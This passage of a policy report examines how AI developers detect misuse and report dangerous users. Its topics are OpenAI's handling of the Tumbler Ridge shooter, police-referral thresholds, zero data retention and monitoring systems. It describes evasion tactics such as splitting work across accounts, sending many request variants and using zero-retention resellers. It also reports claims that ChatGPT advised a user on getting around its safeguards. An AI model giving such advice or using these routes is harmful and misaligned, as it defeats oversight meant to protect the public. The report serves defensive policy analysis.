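Other companies may also have had relevant information. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. If OpenAI had contacted the police, they could have asked Roblox for its records and checked whether she had access to guns. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack, since the police would have had to stay interested in her for eight months.

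### Why OpenAI did not call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said Van Rootselaar's messages did not meet it. On 26 February 2026, its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). He and other ministers had questioned the company two days earlier.

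A threat can be credible without being imminent, since someone may be serious about an attack but have no date in mind. Police have the most time to investigate carefully at that stage. If a developer must wait until a threat is imminent to report it, police may have only hours.

OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that because of these changes, OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She did not say which of the three elements had been missing.

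According to the letter, the work with these experts took place "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably changed at least some of its criteria before the shooting. It evidently did not apply the new criteria to Van Rootselaar's old account in time. Whenever a developer lowers its threshold, it should review the accounts it has already banned for violence, if it still has the conversations. If there were 3,000 such accounts, six people could review them all in about a month, at 20 minutes per account.

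OpenAI also promised Canada direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. It has changed its criteria for notifying police more than the wording it uses to describe them. In its April statement on community safety, OpenAI still says it notifies police of an "imminent and credible risk", but acknowledges that a user may never state a plan. Reviewers could interpret that phrase as strictly as before, or much more loosely.

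### The staff dispute and the number of referrals

On 2 May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had warned internally about the company's failures to alert police when users described plans for violence. They worried about the policies and systems for escalating threats, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026). The Journal put OpenAI's referrals at 15 to 30 a year.

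That is about one referral for every 27 to 53 million of the service's 800 million weekly users. By comparison, OpenAI filed about 700 child-safety reports a day in the first half of 2026. Child abuse material is far more common than serious plans for murder, so the contrast does not prove that OpenAI missed hundreds of attackers. But with so few referrals, each one probably required a long discussion, which would not be possible for a company that made hundreds.

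The June 2025 decision also raises the question of who should make the final decision on referrals. Senior managers may see legal and privacy problems that a reviewer does not. They also have a reason to avoid referrals, since a company that reports its customers may lose some of them, while staying silent has consequences only if an attack follows. At 15 to 30 referrals a year, it would be inexpensive for OpenAI to require managers who overrule a recommendation to give written reasons, and to have an outside expert read those reasons within a day.

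### The lawsuits

Families, survivors and witnesses have brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Victims' families brought seven. The other 30 plaintiffs, who include teachers and students at the school, joined in September, Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new claims, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

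The province announced its own suit on 21 September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). Altman had already apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

Families and survivors sued OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters, alleging that it was negligent not to report the account. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI's argument that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions may well share responsibility, but OpenAI had not given them the warning that its employees wanted to send.

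Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, psychotherapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and state law now limits that duty to victims the therapist can reasonably identify. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and a user who describes shootings in general may not identify a victim. If a court nevertheless found that OpenAI had a similar duty, other developers would probably start reporting more users without waiting for a new law.

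On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she set the release for 8 December and excluded the parts about weapons and explosives. If the released conversations include the June messages, outsiders will be able to check some of what OpenAI's reviewers saw, although the excluded parts may have mattered most.

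The case raises concerns about ChatGPT's responses as well as the missing police report. Corley described its responses to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar's interest in weapons and advised her on how to get around its safeguards. If that is right, a model that refused reliably might have done more good than a better rule for referring users to police.

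### What Canada's bill would require

The Canadian government introduced a bill covering chatbots on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it.

The bill's trigger is "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This trigger does not mention imminence, so it is much wider than the rule OpenAI applied in June 2025, and Van Rootselaar's account might well have met the bill's test. The Commission could narrow the trigger, however, because the bill requires the Commission to consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines.

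The bill would not require companies to report users, since the guidelines would only describe when they "should" do so. Companies would also not have to search conversations for harmful content, and a developer that searched less closely would find fewer users to report.

Chatbots would have a firmer duty to the users themselves. If a user expressed an intention to kill, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct them to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. This could help many people whom nobody would want to report to the police, although a determined attacker could ignore the referral.

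The bill would also make social media companies publish their criteria for notifying police, the number of notifications and the staff they assign to safety. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their crisis-reporting thresholds, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. Canadians could then see whether the number of referrals had changed since Tumbler Ridge.

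In July, the official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026), listed no activity on the bill after its introduction. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but he may have meant separate legislation, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general wanted the bill passed soon even though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

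### How many innocent people a lower threshold would catch

The case for reporting more users is easy to understand after eight deaths. Several OpenAI employees recognised a danger, and the police could have investigated it using powers that no AI company has. Police can search firearms records, talk to a school and check for earlier complaints about the same person.

One argument against reporting users to police is that most people who write about killing never kill anyone. They include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own intrusive thoughts. In an invented example, 100,000 users a year write something violent enough for a reviewer to read, and 20 of them go on to attack someone. The table compares three thresholds for calling the police.

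| Threshold | Attackers reported | Other users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: a stated plan that is about to happen | 5 of 20 | 10 (0.01%) | 33% |
| Middle: serious signs, but no stated plan | 12 of 20 | 1,000 (1%) | 1.2% |
| Low: any worrying pattern | 18 of 20 | 9,998 (10%) | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from strict to middle leads to reports on seven more attackers and 990 more innocent people, or about 141 for each additional attacker. Lowering it again catches six more attackers, with about 1,500 more innocent people reported for each. Reviewers still correctly clear 90% of harmless users at the low threshold, but harmless users outnumber attackers 5,000 to 1, so the remaining 10% far exceeds the number of attackers.

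The harm from these mistakes depends on how the police respond. A visit can go badly, particularly if the person is in a mental health crisis or the officers expect a gun. If one visit in 500 left someone seriously injured, visiting every reported user would lead to about two serious injuries a year under the middle threshold and 20 under the low one. Police could avoid most of this harm by checking their own records first and visiting only if they found another reason for concern, though an innocent person could still end up in a police database because of a short story.

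Users may also stop confiding in the chatbot. A teenager who fears a visit from the police may tell nobody about a violent fantasy, and then no one can point them to help. An Epoch Times article, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access*, argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would endanger users' privacy. The fines may not apply to a missed police report, since the bill only has guidelines on reporting, but a cautious company could still report too many people. Nobody knows how many users would stop confiding, and some of them would be attackers who had learned to hide their plans.

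The middle threshold seems defensible if police begin with a records check, but the low one does not. Developers also have options between a ban and a police report. OpenAI introduced parental controls a few months after it banned Van Rootselaar, and in rare cases it now alerts a teenager's parents, if their accounts are linked, when reviewers see signs of acute distress. A message to a parent is less frightening than a visit from an officer, though it would be the wrong choice if the parent is in danger or is causing the distress.

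Most of the extra work would fall on the police. If OpenAI spent three hours preparing each of the 1,012 reports under the middle threshold, two employees could prepare them all. If the police spent 20 hours on each report, they would need about a dozen full-time officers. The reports would also go to many local forces in many countries, and few of those forces would have received one before.

### The legal routes for a report

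US law lets companies report some dangers, makes them report others, and leaves large gaps in between. The main routes, with the European one, are:

| Route | What triggers it | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure exception | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | A US government agency | None, because reporting is optional |
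| US child abuse reporting law | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | As soon as reasonably possible |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A serious safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
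| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

#### Emergency disclosure

The emergency exception is part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which otherwise restricts covered companies from disclosing the contents of users' messages. The Act offers some support for OpenAI's old threshold because, if it covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could be breaking the law by reporting a user's messages when there is no emergency.

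However, courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied. She was deciding whether to unseal documents, so her finding doesn't settle the point for every case. If other courts agree with her, developers will be freer to report users early, but they may lose the Act's protection for companies that disclose data in good faith.

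The exception also does not plainly cover direct reports to foreign police such as the RCMP, because the Act defines a government agency as an American one. A developer could pass the warning through the FBI, but this would add some delay. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government data requests that it may disclose data to law enforcement in an emergency, and it does not limit this to US agencies.

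Police will usually want more than the first report contains. Outside an emergency, OpenAI gives American police the contents of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. It may accept a foreign court order directly, but otherwise foreign police must go through a treaty process between governments, which can be slow. In the meantime, they can ask OpenAI to preserve the data for 90 days and renew the request for another 90. A preservation request made in June 2025 and renewed once would have expired around December, before the attack.

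OpenAI's policy requires police who ask for data in an emergency to name a contact, describe the danger and explain why they have no time to get a court order. It doesn't specify what OpenAI's own reports to police must include. A local officer who receives one needs to know who the user is, what the user wrote, how sure the reviewers are and whom to call with questions. Writing a form that covers these points would take a few days, but getting police forces to agree on it would take much longer.

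#### Child abuse reports

Companies report child abuse material on a far larger scale. The law does not require them to search for it, but they must send what they find to NCMEC, a nonprofit that runs a 24-hour tip line and passes reports on to the police. They use a standard form, must keep the material for a year, and face large fines if they knowingly fail to report. OpenAI can therefore file 700 reports a day without having staff meet to discuss each one.

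A similar system for threats of violence would be harder to run, because writing about a shooting is usually legal and two careful reviewers can disagree about what it means. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever the user intended, and software can often match it to a known file. Reports of threats could still go to a single recipient, as reports of child abuse images do. A developer with users in thousands of towns cannot keep a contact in every police station, so Bill C-34's proposal to send reports to the RCMP makes sense even for people who want the reporting threshold to stay high.

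#### Incident reports

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Their reporting rules mainly cover incidents, and none had occurred yet. The reports also go to regulators and emergency planners, who do not normally question suspects.

Even the shooting would probably fall outside SB 53. The California law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from particular causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The EU code has a lower threshold. It can require a report within ten days for a single death if the model led to it directly or indirectly, though lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot "indirectly" led to a shooting.

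These laws are more useful for learning from incidents after they happen. A regulator that received reports from every large developer could notice that several had missed the same warning sign. The regulator could not do much about a virologist whom one developer had banned on suspicion, because SB 53 does not treat a ban as an incident.

### Who takes a call about a biological weapon

OpenAI's imminence test is poorly suited to biological threats. A biological weapon takes so long to make that a suspicious project is rarely about to cause harm when a developer first notices it. If the developer waits until harm is imminent, the authorities lose time in which they could quietly find out whether a laboratory exists and what it has ordered. In biological cases, developers should give more weight to how many people could die and less to how soon an attack could happen.

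Some developers already report earlier than that. Anthropic reported the covert platform for virus researchers to government authorities without establishing that anyone there intended harm. OpenAI did not report the users who received dangerous biological instructions after the release of GPT-5, and the law allowed both choices.

In the United States, an AI developer would naturally report such a user to the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. Under US guidance, companies that sell synthetic DNA should contact the nearest coordinator about a suspicious order. An AI developer could do the same, but its evidence is harder to act on. A DNA order comes with a specific sequence and a delivery address, and the seller can decline to ship it, whereas a developer may have thousands of messages, a false name and a network address in another country.

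The police would be the wrong place to report many cases. Some of the researchers Anthropic investigated worked for institutions tied to adversarial states, and telling the local authorities could warn the sponsor of the work. A developer would have to report such cases to its own government, probably to an intelligence agency, and its staff may need security clearances to receive any response.

It is unclear whether any government has an office that can assess these reports at any hour. A general duty officer can answer the phone at night but probably cannot tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. Keeping one virologist available around the clock takes about five people once leave is counted, and the office would also need specialists in other subjects. Governments would be recruiting from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies, which pay far more.

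The desk could also receive more work than it can handle. If Anthropic sent the authorities everything from its 30-day search of adversarial institutions and they reread it all, five or six specialists could be busy full time with one company's reports, most of which would concern ordinary civilian science. A developer should therefore do most of the sorting itself and send a short summary that separates what the user asked for from what its staff suspect.

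A developer and an agency can test these arrangements before they need them. With the agency's agreement, the developer could send a fictional report on a Sunday night and measure how long it takes someone who understands the biology to call back.

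## When the developer keeps no records: zero data retention and privacy law

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a developer processes a business customer's prompt, sends the reply and keeps neither. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives and block the reply. But investigators cannot later reread the conversation, report it, connect it to earlier ones, or search old traffic after learning of a new threat.

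Hiring more analysts does not help, because they cannot read what the developer never stored. A developer therefore has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring stored records for its most capable models. It partly reversed that decision in September, after business customers objected.

### One campaign, with and without records

In an invented example, an attacker spends 30 days preparing and carrying out a break-in, using three accounts.

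| Day | What happens | With 30 days of records | With ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | The attacker asks ordinary questions about one company's software | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
| 8 | The classifier blocks a blunt request | An analyst reads the earlier questions, suspects a security test and keeps watching | An analyst sees at most the flagged session |
| 9–17 | The attacker continues in small steps from a second account | Software links the accounts because both ask about the same company | The accounts look unrelated |
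| 18 | A security firm warns the developer about the attacker's method | Investigators search the past 17 days, find the third account and ban all three | Investigators can only watch for the method from now on |
| 30 | The attack is due to end | The attacker has lost all three accounts | The attacker breaks in |

Some attackers send hundreds of slightly different versions of one request, hoping one gets through, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A classifier that scores each version separately may miss a pattern that is obvious when software analyzes the versions together.

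Records also let software add up weak signs of misuse. Suppose that 2% of an ordinary user's requests look slightly suspicious, compared with 20% of an attacker's. A single suspicious request is weak evidence, because about 64% of ordinary users would send at least one in 50 requests. But if software flags only users who send five or more in 50, it catches 98% of attackers and flags 0.3% of ordinary users. Software can't keep this count without some record of earlier requests.

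Thirty days is still a short time to keep records. It would have been long enough for the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. But if the warning in the example had arrived on day 45, the developer would already have deleted its records of the first half of the campaign.

### What each company keeps

The table shows the main retention periods. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms are current, but their consumer terms and all the entries for Google and Microsoft date from 2025.

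| Company | Consumer chats | Business API, standard terms | Business API, no-storage terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years if the user allows training | 30 days | Nothing, but flagged sessions for up to two years |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days after deletion | Up to 30 days | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Google | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a reviewer has read the chat | 55 days for the Gemini API | Approved cloud customers can opt out of abuse logs |
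| Microsoft | 18 months by default | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can opt out of abuse logs |

ZDR does not cover every feature. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists some that need to store data to work. For example, the company keeps batches of requests for 29 days and can keep uploaded files until the customer deletes them. It may also keep flagged sessions, so an attacker who makes blunt requests can leave a record that a careful attacker would not.

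OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a given customer for a given model when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and read whatever its classifiers flag. This affects far fewer people than a general retention rule. However, OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which would give a hostile customer time to leave.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required records from what it calls covered models to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities are substantially greater than those of earlier models and create more risk if misused. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule also applies to customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud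 service, the cloud provider holds the records, which could add a step when Anthropic needs them for an investigation.

In a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

A ZDR customer can turn on storage for one workspace, a separate area for a project, and keep ZDR everywhere else. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says this technical change normally takes effect right away and takes about an hour at most. Storage applies only to new requests, so a customer that turns it on after a suspected break-in cannot recover data from earlier requests.

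On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets eligible customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until EFS was ready, those customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic thus temporarily gave up detecting misuse across conversations for some of its largest customers, although it had considered this detection essential in June. The 30-day rule still applies to customers without special permission, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change.

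Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists "ZDR abuse" among the ways researchers linked to hostile states evade its controls. Customers of the covert platform for virus researchers kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts without ZDR, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about their software. ZDR abuse helps explain why Anthropic wants basic data retention for advanced biology.

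The 30-day rule would not have stopped this abuse. It covers only Fable and Mythos models, while all five published biology cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Zero-data-retention customers can still use those models without leaving records. Lighter rules are reasonable for weaker models up to a point, but Opus 5 drafted a complete virus grant application in about an hour. Anthropic could close much of the gap by requiring records from any customer that passes on other people's requests, whichever model it uses.

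### The case for keeping nothing

Most customers who choose zero data retention (ZDR) have ordinary reasons. A law firm has to protect its clients' confidential communications, and a drug company has to control who sees reports of side effects. Banks told Anthropic that whenever another company holds their data, they must notify their own customers, update contracts and audit the storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes discussions with more than 100 organisations, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

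Hospitals have a similar interest in confidentiality but may not need ZDR. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows a company to store patient data under strict safeguards. As an alternative to immediate deletion, Anthropic offers hospitals a contract with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The contract does not cover every product, and Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years. Neither ZDR nor the contract fully assures a hospital that nobody outside its staff will see a patient's notes.

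Security teams also worry that stored data could be stolen. A company that uses Claude to find flaws in its own software would leave a list of unfixed flaws with Anthropic for a month. If thousands of companies did the same, Anthropic's storage would be an attractive target for spies. Only deleting the data fully protects against a later leak.

But records can also protect the customer. Software that could compare new requests with a customer's normal work might have detected sooner that a ShinyHunters affiliate was using a stolen key.

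### Monitoring under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to monitor for misuse if they have a legal basis. An AI developer would usually rely on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse. This basis applies only if the monitoring is necessary and users' rights do not outweigh the developer's interest. Where EU or national law requires a company to report something, the company can rely on that duty instead.

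The GDPR gives stronger protection to information about health, religion and political opinions, and people tell chatbots about all three. A legitimate interest alone does not justify processing this information. The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so a developer could defend storing data for safety for 30 days more easily than for several years.

The GDPR may also limit automated bans, because it restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human review. Losing a free chatbot account probably isn't significant enough for the restriction to apply. A freelancer who loses a tool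 needed for work would have a better argument, as would someone reported to the police by software.

Having an analyst approve each ban may not solve this. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an analyst who approved whatever the classifier suggested might not count as human involvement. A developer that automates bans to handle a surge may therefore still need trained people for European appeals.

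Separate EU rules protect the confidentiality of messages. In 2021, lawmakers created a temporary exemption so that email and messaging services could voluntarily scan for child abuse material. They later extended it to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed two more years. The exemption probably matters less to AI developers, because it covers services that people use to write to each other, and a chatbot user writes to a machine. A developer that scans chatbot uploads would mainly have to comply with the GDPR.

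### When a court orders a company to keep data

Privacy law usually pushes companies to delete data, but a court can order them to keep it. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company over copyright and argued that the deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and standard API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ZDR customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

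The extra data was of little use for enforcement. OpenAI stored the data covered by the court's order separately and could use it only to meet its legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). So investigators who learned of a new threat that summer could not simply search it.

According to OpenAI, which was a party to the case and so not a neutral source, the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI said it would remove personal details from the sample, and the request excluded business and API customers. Customers still have reason to worry that their stored conversations could end up in someone else's lawsuit. A developer can avoid this risk by not storing conversations, but a deletion schedule is not enough because a court may not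 respect it.

### What Canada's privacy commissioners found

In May 2026, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. They accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate need to use people's chats to improve its product. But three of the four offices concluded that it should have obtained express consent, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

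The commissioners also found that OpenAI had not met its obligations on retaining and disposing of data, according to the *OpenAI Investigation Report of Findings* from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia. The investigation was about training, so it did not settle how long a developer may keep a conversation to investigate misuse.

Less than three months earlier, Canadian ministers had questioned OpenAI about its failure to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A developer can try to satisfy both sets of officials by deleting most conversations on a fixed schedule and keeping the few that suggest danger, but it would still have to explain why it considered those few dangerous.

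The British Columbia commissioner's office went further than the joint findings. It concluded that OpenAI could not comply with the province's privacy law even if it followed every recommendation, because the law is "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work. The commissioner asked the provincial government to reform the law.

### Keeping flags, scores or identifiers

A developer can recover some of the visibility into misuse that it loses under ZDR by storing a small part of the conversation. The simplest option is to keep only what a classifier flags. Analysts can then read the worst requests, and the developer stores nothing about most users. But the classifier may miss a campaign made of harmless-looking requests, or flag only a fragment that makes little sense without the rest.

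A developer can also keep a risk score for each request and delete the text. In the earlier example, 50 yes-or-no marks per user were enough to catch 98% of attackers. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic could keep safety scores for up to seven years when it flagged a chat. From scores alone, an analyst can see that something is wrong but not what the user was doing. Scores also go out of date, because investigators who discover a new form of misuse can retrain the classifier but cannot run it on deleted text.

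The anonymous identifiers that OpenAI asks businesses to attach to their end users can also help, because a developer can count suspicious requests per identifier without knowing anyone's name. Anthropic's version, called a user profile, contains no prompts or replies, and the company keeps it even for ZDR customers. This only works if the business assigns the identifiers honestly. A reseller relay could give one person a new identifier for every request, or give all its customers the same one.

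### Letting the customer do the monitoring

EFS stores the full conversations in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of activity for signs of serious hacking, biological misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

The customer therefore has to review the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated companies will need staff for this. If a bank's employees hold a million conversations a day, and the software makes mistakes at the same rate as in the earlier staffing example, the bank would receive about 50 false flags a day, enough work for two analysts. A law firm with 1,000 conversations a day would receive one about every 20 days. Reviewing it would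 be very little work, but the lawyer who did so might never have judged a hacking case before.

This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief using its key, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. If the covert platform for virus researchers had qualified for EFS, its operators would have received the warnings about their own users. Anthropic therefore has to check customers carefully before it gives them this control.

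OpenAI does more of the enforcement itself. Its system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across conversations without letting staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that when the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information even if the customer does nothing.

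An analyst who sees only a label such as "cyber, high" cannot tell a security tester from a criminal. Customers who appeal can share the conversation with OpenAI, but an innocent law firm might have to choose between losing access and revealing a client's secrets. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, read the disputed conversation.

Neither company has made clear how well its system can connect accounts that belong to different customers. The espionage group in 2025 spread its work over many accounts. If three unrelated customers each stored a third of a campaign's data under separate keys, each third could look harmless.

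These systems also took months to arrange. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its version with early customers in August and planned a broader rollout in September. Anthropic announced a phased launch for the autumn. Customers who choose EFS also lose some features, including batch processing. A developer that starts designing private monitoring only when a dangerous model is ready will have to delay the model, release it with weaker detection, or require ordinary storage.

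### Encrypting ordinary users' chats

In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption, which would protect ChatGPT messages with a key held on the user's device. It wanted to make private conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". Fully automated systems would look for misuse, and only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers.

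These goals partly conflict. ChatGPT has to process a readable version of the message to answer it, so a classifier can check it at that point. But if the classifier finds a serious threat, a reviewer needs to be able to read the text, which would require an exception to the encryption. Users would have to trust OpenAI to keep that exception narrow.

Encryption would also make old conversations much harder to search. If OpenAI had encrypted every chat before it changed its criteria for police referrals, staff could not have applied the new criteria to earlier conversations that the old system had not flagged. OpenAI could have users' devices run new checks on stored chats, but a dangerous user could delete the chats or stop using the app.

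For ordinary consumers, encrypted storage with a short period in which automated systems can check for patterns seems better than permanent records or none. OpenAI would still miss some slow, careful attackers, but it would hold far fewer private conversations that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

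## Who may read dangerous conversations: reviewers as a security risk

The people who review stored conversations can also leak them. A specialist who judges a flagged conversation about a virus or attack code sees material that could help a terrorist or a thief, along with any private details the user typed. Adding reviewers shortens the queue but increases the number of people who could copy this information.

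An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. A trained virologist may learn little from any one flagged conversation, but the collection is more hazardous because some of the conversations got past the safeguards, and anyone who read hundreds of them could work out how. A developer can reduce the hazard by hiding blocked replies from analysts, who can often judge a case from the user's requests alone.

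The risk also grows with the number of reviewers, so a better filter improves security as well as saving salaries. In the earlier staffing example, the service employed 27 specialists if it had a good second filter and about 438 if it didn't. Suppose each specialist has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year. The chance that at least one does is under 3% for the smaller team and about 35% for the larger.

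Limiting what each person can open also reduces the security risk. At 590 flags a day, 30 days of records hold 17,700 flagged conversations. An analyst who can open only assigned cases, at 36 a day, would see about 760 of them in that time.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rated and criticised the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI could improve them, for example by making ChatGPT flatter its users less. The project was not misuse enforcement, but it is an example of wide access to private conversations.

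The contractors did not see usernames. But *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says they could see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and roughly where they lived. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might read them. When Cox asked where OpenAI told users about this, the company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page.

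Other companies use people to check their chatbots' answers. Anthropic says it does this for users who opt in, after removing account identifiers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that some projects on personalising its AI allow them to see it.

Cox saw leaked internal documents and real prompts. Whoever showed them to him may have wanted to expose a privacy problem, but someone with the same access could have leaked a dangerous laboratory method.

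### What redaction misses

OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter masks personal details in the conversations before contractors read them. OpenAI released a public version of the model on 22 April 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). In one standard test, OpenAI found that this version caught 98% of personal details, and that 94% of what it masked was personal.

If the filter has a 2% chance of missing each personal detail, it has about an 18% chance of missing at least one in a conversation that contains ten. OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own work, which may do better, since a little extra training raised the model's combined accuracy score from 54% to 96% on one specialised set of text. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool".

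The public version of the filter looks for eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. A reader could still identify a user who gives no name but mentions being the only vet on a small island. The filter also has no category for hazardous science, so it would leave a method for growing a pathogen untouched.

Redaction can also remove evidence an enforcement analyst may need, such as the delivery address for a laboratory order or the date of a planned attack, because the filter masks addresses and private dates. A developer could let the analyst unmask a detail by giving a reason, which the system would record.

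OpenAI aims to limit misuse review to a much smaller group. Under its plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages, "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers" would handle the few cases that need a person, though the company did not explain how it would vet them.

Project Lily's contractors had a different job, so the project does not contradict that plan. Still, vetting the enforcement team achieves less if hundreds of other people can read similar material. Engineers could keep flagged conversations out of the contractors' stream without new staff, but the classifier misses some dangerous conversations, and those would stay in.

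### Insider cases at AI developers

Two US prosecutions of engineers at AI developers concern company secrets, not users' conversations. In March 2024, the Department of Justice charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential AI files while secretly working for companies in China.

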